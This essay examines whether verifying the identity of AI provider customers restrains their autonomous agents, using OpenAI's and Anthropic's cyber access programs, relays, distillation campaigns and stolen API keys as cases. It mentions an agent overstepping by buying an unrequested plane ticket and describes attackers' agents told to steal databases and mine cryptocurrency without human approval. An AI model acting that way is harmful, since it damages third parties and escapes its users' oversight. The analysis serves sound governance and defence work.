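# Whether knowing the customer constrains what the customer's AI agents do

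## The argument that identity restrains agents

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, called *providers* here, train large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. A *customer* is the person or organization that holds an account with a provider. Many customers only type questions into a chat window, but others connect the model to their own software and let it work through a task in many steps with little human input. A model working this way is an *agent*. It can write and run programs, search files, send messages or buy goods. When OpenAI began a scheme for cybersecurity customers in early 2026, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described models that worked on their own for hours or even days.

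An agent that can find and repair flaws in one company's software can also exploit flaws in another's. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they have also begun to use *identity verification*, which means checking documents or records to tie an account to a real person or registered organization. They hope that people whose names are on file will keep their agents within the rules. How far that hope is justified depends largely on how agents work, because most of an agent runs on the customer's computers.

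### One request, there and back

Suppose a small security firm tests its clients' servers for weak points and has built an agent to do the first round of checks. The agent's program runs on the firm's own machine. An engineer asks it to find out which services a server exposes and gives it a list of tools, such as one that runs commands and one that reads files. The program sends the task and the tool list to the provider, whose computers run the model.

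The model cannot run a command itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the process. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a command that probes the server's address. The firm's program reads the request, runs the command on the firm's machine, and sends the provider a new message containing the conversation so far and the command's output. The model then requests another command, and the process repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

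So the provider receives the tool descriptions, the conversation, and whatever results the firm's program returns, all as text. The code that carries out each tool stays with the firm. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but according to the same page, the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves. The customer's software also runs the tools for which Anthropic publishes a standard format, such as those for shell commands and browser control.

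The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, count it as part of the agent alongside the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, observes that a model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once it sits in a loop with tools and lasting memory, and that the capability then lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. OpenAI reports from practice, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that sophisticated scaffolds draw increasingly strong abilities out of existing models by using more computation on each task. Two customers who pay for the same model may therefore have agents of very different power.

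In the example, the firm is both the customer and the *operator*, meaning whoever builds and runs the agent. But if an outsider gets the firm's access key and builds an agent with it, the outsider is the operator and the firm is still the customer. If the firm sells its agent as a product, the person who buys it and types in a task is an *end user*, who may have no account with the provider.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, similarly distinguishes between a model developer, a system deployer and a user. In its example, OpenAI develops the model, an application company builds a scheduling assistant on top of it, and that company's customer tells the assistant which meetings to arrange. If OpenAI checks the identity of its account holder here, it learns who the application company is, but not who is arranging the meetings.

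### Where know-your-customer for AI came from

The practice of checking customers comes from banking, where it is called *know your customer*, or KYC. US law requires financial institutions not only to identify their customers but also to assess the risk each one poses, examine risky customers more closely, find out who ultimately owns corporate customers, monitor activity and report anything suspicious. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) describe how slowly the system took effect. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, some of whom split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

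Microsoft extended the term to AI in May 2023 in *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint by its president, Brad Smith. Smith (2023) proposed three duties, which he called "KY3C". Developers of powerful models should know the cloud their models run on. The public should be able to recognize AI-made content by a label. For sensitive uses, whichever company deals directly with a customer should know that customer. Smith left open who should collect and keep the customer's data.

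Egan and Heim's proposal later that year was more detailed and narrower. They wanted the US government to require KYC from compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, for any customer whose computing passed a threshold. They suggested setting it at the amount used to train a model like GPT-4, a training run estimated to cost $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. The proposal covered the training of new models and expressly excluded *inference*, the running of an existing model. A footnote mentioned AI agents as possible customers, reasoning that a runaway AI system trying to rent chips for itself should fail a check that requires a legal entity.

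Both proposals are no longer active, and neither was designed for customers who run someone else's finished model inside an agent. As Ansari points out, KYC for training deals with large, identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs, whereas KYC for model access must handle large numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs.

Providers now verify some of their customers. Anthropic asks certain users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use before approving access to its Daybreak cybersecurity program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift in focus from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

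### Five premises

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or imprison it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose linking its actions to somebody who can answer for them, much as licence plates and registries link cars to drivers. The name need not be public, so long as an authorized party can look it up when something goes wrong. The researchers expect such links to discourage misuse and to make people more willing to deal with other people's agents, since anyone harmed could seek redress.

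Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one human or corporate entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. They think the prospect of being traced may deter even harm that nobody can prevent, such as a criminal using an agent to defraud a stranger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly includes a principle of traceable identity, under which people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization.

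He, Shan and colleagues (2026) state the argument most firmly in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which describes a national identity system for agents in China. They grant that monitoring, reputation and technical constraints are useful, but they argue that a person can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and "still have no defendant". In their view, only a reliable way to trace a harmful act to a definite legal person carries legal force.

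For a provider that verifies its customers, the argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Verification ties the account to a responsible person or organization.
2. That person or organization stands behind the use made of the account.
3. Harmful conduct by an agent comes to light, and somebody ties it to the account.
4. Consequences follow that outweigh what the customer stood to gain.
5. The customer is able to restrain the agent.

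If all five hold, verified customers will keep their agents within limits.

A document check establishes only that a certain person or company was behind the account when the provider looked. Under the second premise, the account holder remains responsible over time and also answers for what employees and end users do through the account. Companies already answer for their staff in many settings. Chan and colleagues add that linking an agent to a person can help even when that person is only partly to blame, because a manager who reviewed the agent's actions, or the corporation that employed its user, may carry some of the responsibility. However, a definite legal person may be a straw man fronting for whoever is really responsible, as He and colleagues caution.

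The third premise requires both discovery and *attribution*, meaning linking a harmful act to the account whose model calls produced it. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all authenticate their accounts and can trace requests to them, though in varying depth. Attribution also requires evidence from where the harm occurred, which may be hard to find. Shavit and colleagues concede that some victims never get the chance to ask an agent for identification, for instance when the agent only helped a hacker develop the attack.

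Deterrence then depends on both the chance of discovery and the size of the punishment. A customer tempted to misuse an agent has to weigh the gain against the loss multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the gain is worth $10,000 and the loss would be $200,000, misuse stops being worthwhile once the customer puts that chance above 5 percent. Possible losses include a closed account, a lawsuit and a criminal charge. Verification arguably makes losing an account a heavier penalty, since someone who has shown a passport cannot so easily return under another name. Heavy penalties can make up for unreliable detection, but they have no effect if the chance of detection is zero.

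The first four premises give the customer a reason to behave, but the agent is what acts, so the argument needs the fifth. The customer is well placed to restrain the agent, because whoever controls the scaffold decides which tools it gets, which actions need a human's approval, how long it may run before somebody reviews it, and how to shut it off. Shavit and colleagues recommend all of these controls. They also imagine an honest user who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Threatening the user with punishment would not have helped, since the user never wanted the ticket.

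The five premises may be true of some customers and not others. All five may hold for a hospital, while the first may be false for a thief using someone else's passport. The argument can therefore fail for the customers who matter most even if it holds for the majority.

### The case that identity does not help

The opposing argument is that a provider that sees only model calls cannot tell permitted autonomous use from forbidden use, whoever the customer is.

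A limit on autonomous use may require that a person approve certain steps, that the agent touch only systems whose owners have agreed, or that it stop after some hours without supervision. Whether the customer complies depends on what happens on its premises and in its dealings with other people, but the provider receives only text. In the case of the security firm, that text contains a command that probes a server, perhaps with a line in the instructions saying that the server's owner has consented. A firm without a signed contract can send exactly the same words as a firm with one. The calls can also be identical whether an engineer is approving every command or the program is running unattended all night. The program can even omit or invent parts of the results it returns.

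If a permitted job and a forbidden job produce the same text, any rule the provider applies to that text will either block both or allow both. Better classifiers would not change this, because the provider never received the information that distinguishes the two jobs.

A limit on use has to distinguish between different things the same customer might do, and verifying the customer's identity does not do that. A firm has the same identity whether or not it has a contract. At best, identity helps the provider guess how the customer will use the agent, and the provider makes that guess before the agent has done anything.

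A customer can also divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that some serious risks may show only across several interactions. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, and the existing safety checks compatible with this arrangement judge each interaction separately. OpenAI also says it may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Egan and Heim describe a similar problem with rented chips, where a provider can easily collect a customer's statement of intended use but may find it hard to verify.

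On this view, the analogy with banking breaks down over monitoring. A bank monitors transfers that it carries out itself, but a model provider carries out hardly any of what an agent does. It returns the next piece of text, and the customer's machine does the rest. A provider can adopt the passport checks in KYC easily enough, but it has much less activity to monitor. He and colleagues worry about visibility without attribution, where an offence can be seen but not traced to anyone. A provider that knows its customers but can't see what their agents do has the opposite problem, because it can identify a person but has no offence to charge them with.

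The two arguments conflict mainly over the third premise. A defender of identity checks can answer that the provider need not see the misconduct. Licence plates work because a witness reports the number, and a victim, a security company or the police might likewise notice what an agent did and trace it to an account. This reply is stronger for a break-in, which somebody may discover, than for violations of a rule that a human must approve each purchase. An agent could break that rule many times before anyone had reason to complain.

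## What identity verification establishes

The first premise in the case for identity checks is that verification ties an account to a responsible person or organization. A provider deciding whether to give an applicant access to a model that can break into computers would also like to know the applicant's occupation, what they plan to do with the model, and whether they can run an agent without losing control of it.

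A person can have a good record on one of these and not on the others. A criminal may hold a genuine passport. A penetration tester, hired by the owners of computer systems to break in and report weak points, may have a grudge against a former employer. Another tester may be honest and skilled but leave an agent running overnight with access to the wrong network. All three would correctly pass a passport check, because they are who they say they are.

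OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that before it could responsibly widen access, it would need to be surer of who its users are, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. Checking a passport helps only with the first of these.

Providers cannot simply train hacking skills out of a model, because defenders need them too. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a *trusted-access program*, which loosens a model's safeguards for customers the provider has verified and approved.

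### How OpenAI admits customers to Daybreak

OpenAI's program began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. Since August it has had two levels. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as sorting reported flaws by urgency, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for customers who need to attack systems to test them, and it includes models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some may hold Red access as an exception.

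Red access unlocks far more than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only with Red access, completed 95.0 percent. Blue approval does not loosen the safeguards at all on the newer GPT-6.2 models. Applicants who give OpenAI relatively little evidence therefore get relatively little additional help, at least with the most dangerous tasks.

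An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, and secure the account before the identity check can start. To secure it, OpenAI requires a setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Persona, an outside company, then runs the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check uses a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

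As Biometric Update points out, the ID check and the hardware key serve different purposes. The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects the account at later logins. The key gives OpenAI good reason to believe that the person logging in is the one who showed the passport, or someone they gave the key to. Without it, a passport shown in March would be little evidence of who was logging in by June. Neither control identifies who designed the agent that then runs for hours under that login.

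Biometric Update describes the verification process as helping OpenAI determine whether an account belongs to a real user engaged in legitimate security work. A passport and a laptop that passes a health check are much better evidence that the user is real than that the user does legitimate security work.

Even the identity check can go wrong. OpenAI disclosed a technical issue in its verification process that led it to remove access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It called this its own error and asked people who received its notice to verify again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not describe the fault or accuse these members of misusing the models. But it evidently no longer trusted the original checks, so for some time these accounts had looser safeguards because of a verification that OpenAI later set aside.

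OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process for organizations. The organization fills in an intake form about itself and its security work. Persona then emails the contact named on the form to carry out a *Know Your Business* check, the corporate counterpart of a passport check. After that, OpenAI reviews the organization's eligibility and suitability and decides whether to grant Blue, Red or both. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest specialized model, requires approval in addition to Red.

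The business check ties the account to a company, and the company decides which of its employees may use it. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that an earlier ID-based check by OpenAI also focused on verifying individual organizations, not individual users. This may be enough for accountability, since a company can usually find out which employee did what, but OpenAI has to rely on the company to know who is using the account.

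In *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organizations, OpenAI writes that its requirements for identification and professional information are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 6, 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. Defense Access covers much the same everyday work as Daybreak Blue. Red Team Access is for organizations that imitate attackers, whether testing firms or in-house *red teams* that attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for authorized testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out each tier's requirements and separates what applicants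 must support with evidence from what they need only attest, or formally declare true.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence the applicant supplies | What the applicant attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID; for an organization, also its legal name, address and registration number | For an organization, security controls such as multi-factor login |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | All of the above, plus proof of security work, such as accreditations, testers' certificates or redacted test reports | Stronger login security, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network connections |
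| Specialized Access | Organizations only | Proof of authority to test systems of this kind, and an account of the work that Red Team Access does not allow | All of the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and on Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government and sets no deadline for these reviews.

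Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work but do not have to document it, while Red Team Access requires evidence. An established testing firm can qualify to apply with any one of several proofs in its own name, such as accreditation from a body like CREST, which certifies penetration-testing companies, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

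In-house teams must meet more requirements. They need proof of their employer's security program, such as a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, or a program that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders to report security flaws. They must also name the team and its leader, and show the team's experience through certificates, public research or a redacted internal report.

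Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. A fraudster would therefore have to fool an accreditation body or a registrar as well as Anthropic, which is considerably harder than writing a convincing false account of their career.

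Applicants attest to their internal practices, such as whether they run background checks on testers or limit which outside addresses their machines can reach. In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask for the approvals themselves. The documented facts therefore mostly concern who the applicant is and what work it does, while Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for much of what bears on how it will behave.

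Outside the cyber program, Anthropic has asked some other users for identification since April 2026. A prompt may appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of what Anthropic calls routine integrity checks. Persona collects the documents here too, and accepts only physical, government-issued photo ID. It rejects employee badges and student cards, so the check does not try to establish an occupation. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It may still ban an account after verification, for instance because the user is under 18 or has repeatedly broken its rules. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expected the checks to make activity easier to track and to deter some hacking. It also expected some users to switch to providers that ask for no ID or to run models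 on their own machines, which people with something to hide have more reason than most to do.

### Intent and competence

Both programs ask applicants what they plan to do. An attacker can copy an honest applicant's answer word for word, so the answer alone is weak evidence of intent. When OpenAI launched its program, it acknowledged that intent is hard to judge from what people write, giving the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Anthropic forbids requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, but attackers are unlikely to state it.

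The answers do have legal force. In the participation terms that OpenAI published under the program's earlier name, an organization warrants that everything on its intake form is true and promises to report any material change. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach of the contract, which gives OpenAI firm grounds to close the account without showing that the customer harmed anyone. The duty to report changes formally covers customers whose plans change after approval, but it relies on a customer who has turned to misuse to report it.

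OpenAI seems to think that identity checks don't establish intent. When it expanded the program in April 2026, it wrote that riskier capabilities call for stronger verification, clearer signals of intent and better visibility into use. Better ID checks would provide only stronger verification.

Competence is harder to assess because it covers several skills. The certificates that Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access, such as the OSCP, come from examinations in offensive security, so they are good evidence that a tester knows how to break into a system and probably also that the tester is aware of the need for permission. Running an agent also requires other skills, such as confining it to the right machines and noticing when it starts doing something nobody asked for. An excellent tester who has always typed commands by hand may never have practiced these skills.

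Anthropic's requirement that Red Team applicants attest to outbound network controls is the closest either program comes to testing this skill. If these controls work, an agent cannot reach an address the applicant has not allowed, even if the agent makes mistakes. But Anthropic does not verify the controls, and organizations seeking Defense Access need not declare them.

When OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red levels, it warned that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model pursues something its user did not want. It recommended that customers run security agents in isolated environments, monitor their actions, and specify which systems they may touch. It also strongly encouraged customers of Codex, its tool for programming with agents, to switch from a mode that gives the agent full access to the machine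 to one in which an automatic reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. A customer who ignored these sensible precautions could still have passed the identity check, the business check and the review of its intended use.

### When every check is right

Suppose a real penetration-testing firm, accredited by CREST, gains Red Team Access from Anthropic, along with the separate approval it needs for client work. The firm has a contract to test a hospital's servers, but an employee gives the firm's AI agent the address of a server at a nearby clinic, which the contract does not cover. The employee may have misread the contract, or may hope to find a flaw and win the clinic as a client. Either way, the agent begins probing a system that the firm has no permission to test.

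The firm's application to Anthropic was truthful. The firm exists, it tests systems for a living, and the employee belongs to the team it named. More thorough document checks would have made no difference, because no document was false. The firm lacked permission to test one particular server, which depends on an agreement with the clinic. A provider can't confirm such permission when it admits a testing firm, because the firm takes on new clients all the time and has not yet met many of the people whose permission it will need.

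Admission may also remove a safeguard that would have stopped the employee. In May 2026, OpenAI published two models' responses to a request to run an exploit against a live website. The request gave the site's address but didn't mention who owned it. GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access declined and offered to help check systems that the user's own organization owned. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and tried it on a local test copy. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate a benefit for approved customers, and the address was a placeholder, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.5-Cyber would treat a target that looked suspicious. But it does show that admission can remove a refusal that didn't depend on whether the user had permission, leaving the customer to judge that.

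A defender of these programs can reply that an occupation check may be useful because it selects customers with something to lose, and that it was never meant to predict every act. A testing firm depends on its clients' trust, and it could lose those clients and its accreditation if it became known that the firm had broken into a stranger's server. Customers now also have reason to protect their access to the models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such access as a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Escape, a company that builds offensive security tools, announced its admission to Anthropic's program, which suggests that membership is valuable to its business.

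OpenAI's published terms also give customers more to lose. Most customers must cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties because of a use that broke the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. OpenAI can also end access without a refund.

Standing of this kind makes misuse easier to deter. For a customer with $10,000 to gain and $200,000 to lose, misuse stops being profitable once the chance of being caught reaches 5 percent. For a firm that would lose a business worth $5 million, a chance of 0.2 percent is enough. On this view, an accreditation works rather like a deposit. It does little to predict what the firm will do next week, but the firm has spent years earning it and would lose it by behaving badly.

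This is a good reply for established organizations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Bank of America, Cisco and the large security company CrowdStrike among the early participants, and it seems unlikely that any of them would risk its reputation to break into a clinic. The reply is weaker for an independent researcher who has shown a passport and described some work, or for a firm just over a year old with two certified testers and one client reference. Somebody could even set up such a firm to gain access, though having to wait a year and employ two qualified people would put off most criminals.

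The reply also fails to distinguish the firm from the employee, who chose the target in the example. If the clinic finds out, the firm may lose its accreditation and its largest clients, but the employee may lose only a job. An employee who has already decided to resign has even less to lose. The firm's standing therefore restrains the agent only indirectly, by giving the firm a reason to supervise its staff and limit which addresses its agents can reach.

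## When someone other than the customer is using the account

A testing firm is responsible for what its employees do, so it has a reason to supervise them. But many people who use a provider's models do not work for the account holder. Some use a product the customer built, some buy access from a reseller, and some have stolen a customer's key. The second premise, that the customer is responsible for how the account is used, has to hold for these users too.

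### Strangers with permission

Suppose a company sells a study app to 40,000 chemistry students and runs it on OpenAI's models. Every student's question reaches OpenAI through the company's account, so OpenAI has one customer rather than 40,000. If one student asks how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI receives that request from the company.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and when an organization repeatedly sends high-risk ones, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model, so one student's requests could cause all the other students to lose the app.

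To prevent this, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a string of characters that stays the same for each end user. The company can make one by hashing the student's email address, which means running it through a function that always turns the same address into the same output but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that fifty requests over three weeks came from one person. If it is confident that this person has broken its rules, it can block that identifier without affecting anyone else's access, though it currently has no way to lift such a block.

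The identifier shows which requests belong together, but not who sent them. Only the company can connect it to an email address, which may not lead to a real name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session identifier instead for visitors who have not logged in, and this presumably changes when the visitor comes back. The same page advises developers to know their customers by making them register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. How much anyone knows about the student therefore depends on what the company asked for.

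A blocked student can also sign up again with another email address and receive a new identifier. OpenAI tells developers that its blocks work only if the developers stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It does not require identifiers. The blocks it describes are currently for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they may not apply to a user who misuses an app for hacking. A dishonest company could presumably invent identifiers, for instance by giving one heavy user a new one every hour, since OpenAI has no list of the company's users to check them against.

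A provider can still tell end users apart with two companies in between, as long as both pass the identifier on. Vercel, for example, runs a *gateway*, a service that forwards developers' requests to many providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards a developer's identifiers to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. If the gateway has to switch a request to another provider, the identifier goes with the request.

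The second premise holds reasonably well for an honest customer in permitted chains of this kind. The company does not control what students type, but it can lose its whole business with OpenAI if it ignores repeated warnings, so it has a reason to police its users even though OpenAI doesn't know who they are. That reason is weaker for a company set up to serve bad actors, which has little business to lose.

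### Products built on a less guarded model

This matters more in trusted-access programs, where customers get looser safeguards because they have passed certain checks. If such a customer puts the model into a product, the product's users may get the same looser safeguards without having passed those checks.

By default, Anthropic lets members of its cyber program use their access only for work on their own organization's systems. To serve clients, a member needs separate approval for each service or product, and a named company officer must sign off. Anthropic distinguishes three types of external use. In a *managed service*, the member's staff use Claude to do security work for a client, who receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. In a *constrained product*, clients use a defensive tool built on Claude but can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic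 accepts applications for these products only at the Defense Access level, and only if it can retain the data. An *unconstrained product* is anything else that clients use, such as a chat window where they write their own prompts. Anthropic lists this type as "not yet available".

Anthropic does not give a reason, but its definitions suggest one. In a managed service, an employee of a verified firm decides what to ask the model. In a constrained product, the firm makes most of those decisions when it builds the tool. In an unconstrained product, the decisions would fall to a stranger whom Anthropic has not verified. The firm would be in much the same position as the study app, but with a model that refuses far less. A per-user identifier would help Anthropic block the stranger afterwards, but an agent might already have broken into something by then.

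Anthropic also lets people who use platforms that other companies build on Claude link their accounts and apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access themselves. The check then applies to the person who will be giving the instructions, as the argument from identity requires.

Even a constrained product leaves its users some choices. Someone using a tool that looks for flaws in code cannot write the prompt, but can upload code that runs on somebody else's server and read the findings. Limiting these products to Defense Access reduces the danger, because that tier does not cover developing attack tools or testing systems by breaking into them.

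OpenAI sets nearly the same limit. Its published terms for trusted access let a customer use the program only for the customer's own personnel. The customer may not share its approved credentials with third parties, or share or sell the capabilities they unlock without written consent. In its onboarding guide for Daybreak, OpenAI defines internal use to exclude customer-facing traffic, security services offered to outsiders, and product features that pass along other people's requests.

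Companies that want to serve clients can apply to OpenAI's partner program instead. Partners can either build approved capabilities into products with limited workflows and curated outputs, or run managed services in which their trained staff operate the model. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported when the program began in June 2026 that clients benefit from the model while only the partner has direct access to it.

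The terms for government users are stricter. OpenAI limits these users to defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure. It prohibits resale, proxying, embedding the model in a product, and any use by downstream third parties. The commercial terms allow exceptions with written consent, but the government terms list no such exception. Contractors may use the access only within the approved scope. For example, a defence contractor could use it to protect a ministry's network, but not for the ordinary security of its own offices.

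OpenAI restricts ordinary accounts as well. Its *Business terms* forbid customers from giving their credentials to third parties or reselling or leasing access to an account, and its 2025 services agreement also bans buying, selling or transferring the keys that programs use to log in. The study app does not break these rules, because it sells a product and does not share its key.

The trusted-access terms also make the customer responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials, and require it to notify OpenAI at once if it suspects unauthorized use. On paper, this fully secures the second premise, since the customer answers for the account no matter who uses it. In practice, this liability gives the customer a reason to protect its credentials but does not deter a thief, and it may even make misuse more attractive because the account is in someone else's name.

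### Relays

American AI companies ban the use of their models in China, and a large business helps users get around the ban. A *relay*, also called a transfer station, is an unauthorized service that passes its customers' requests to AI providers through a pool of its own accounts. It gives customers its own keys. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that requests reach the provider only from the relay, so the provider cannot tell who sent them or from which country.

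*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing, quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Anthropic's Claude.

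The best measure of the market's size comes from Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic. Markovic reports that its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. Nearly all ran one of two free programs by the same developer, so starting a relay seems to take little skill.

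These are counts of servers, and a server may have many users or none. To gauge use, the researchers looked at a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, and over eight days in late August these users uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they received. The researchers could not read the requests, so they could not tell what the users were doing, but they thought the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. The imbalance would also fit the use of agents, because an agent's program resends the whole conversation at every step and often gets only a short command in return.

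Anthropic can see more because the requests arrive on its own servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic calls these campaigns illicit *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission.

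In some cases, even the end users did not know whose model they were using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests to Claude from an IT worker handling data from a Russian defence agency.

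Neither of them knew that Anthropic was involved, so fear of its penalties could not have restrained them. The person who typed the request had no relationship with Anthropic, and the supposed account holder was a false identity. Only Moonshot or DeepSeek was answerable for the use in the sense the second premise requires, and their names were not on the accounts.

The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, described the same problem in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the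 agencies, the companies used transfer stations to evade regional bans and make their activity harder to trace, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

The advisory is mainly about the loss of American technology. Copying a model is a different offence from sending an agent to hack a hospital, but both can use the same relays. MITRE, a US research organization that catalogues attack techniques, notes in *AI Service Proxies* that attackers may use such services to generate hacking commands or text for deceptive emails.

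### Stolen keys

Relays also buy stolen access. Companies often accidentally expose their keys in public code, apps or websites, and criminals collect these keys and sell them through brokers. According to Anthropic, thieves can resell the keys, run agents at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, because the activity appears to come from the rightful owner.

An attacker with stolen keys can pass as the customer for weeks. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude for a month, entirely on stolen keys, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks and compromised a French retail chain in that time. Another group took an AI vendor's keys and then attacked about thirty AI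 companies in four days. In each case the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached.

If Anthropic had checked the passport of every customer in these cases, its records would have identified the victims of the theft. Investigators could then have warned those customers, but a warning would have led to the attacker only if the customer had kept evidence of the break-in.

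Attackers have also begun to build agents that look for model access and then run on what they find. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's program sent the decoy its full instructions, which were for the model to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking a human for approval. The operators stayed anonymous and did not risk losing an account of their own.

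During the monitoring period, the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for model services, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files. The count gives a sense of how many people are looking for free access, but it doesn't measure how often they get it.

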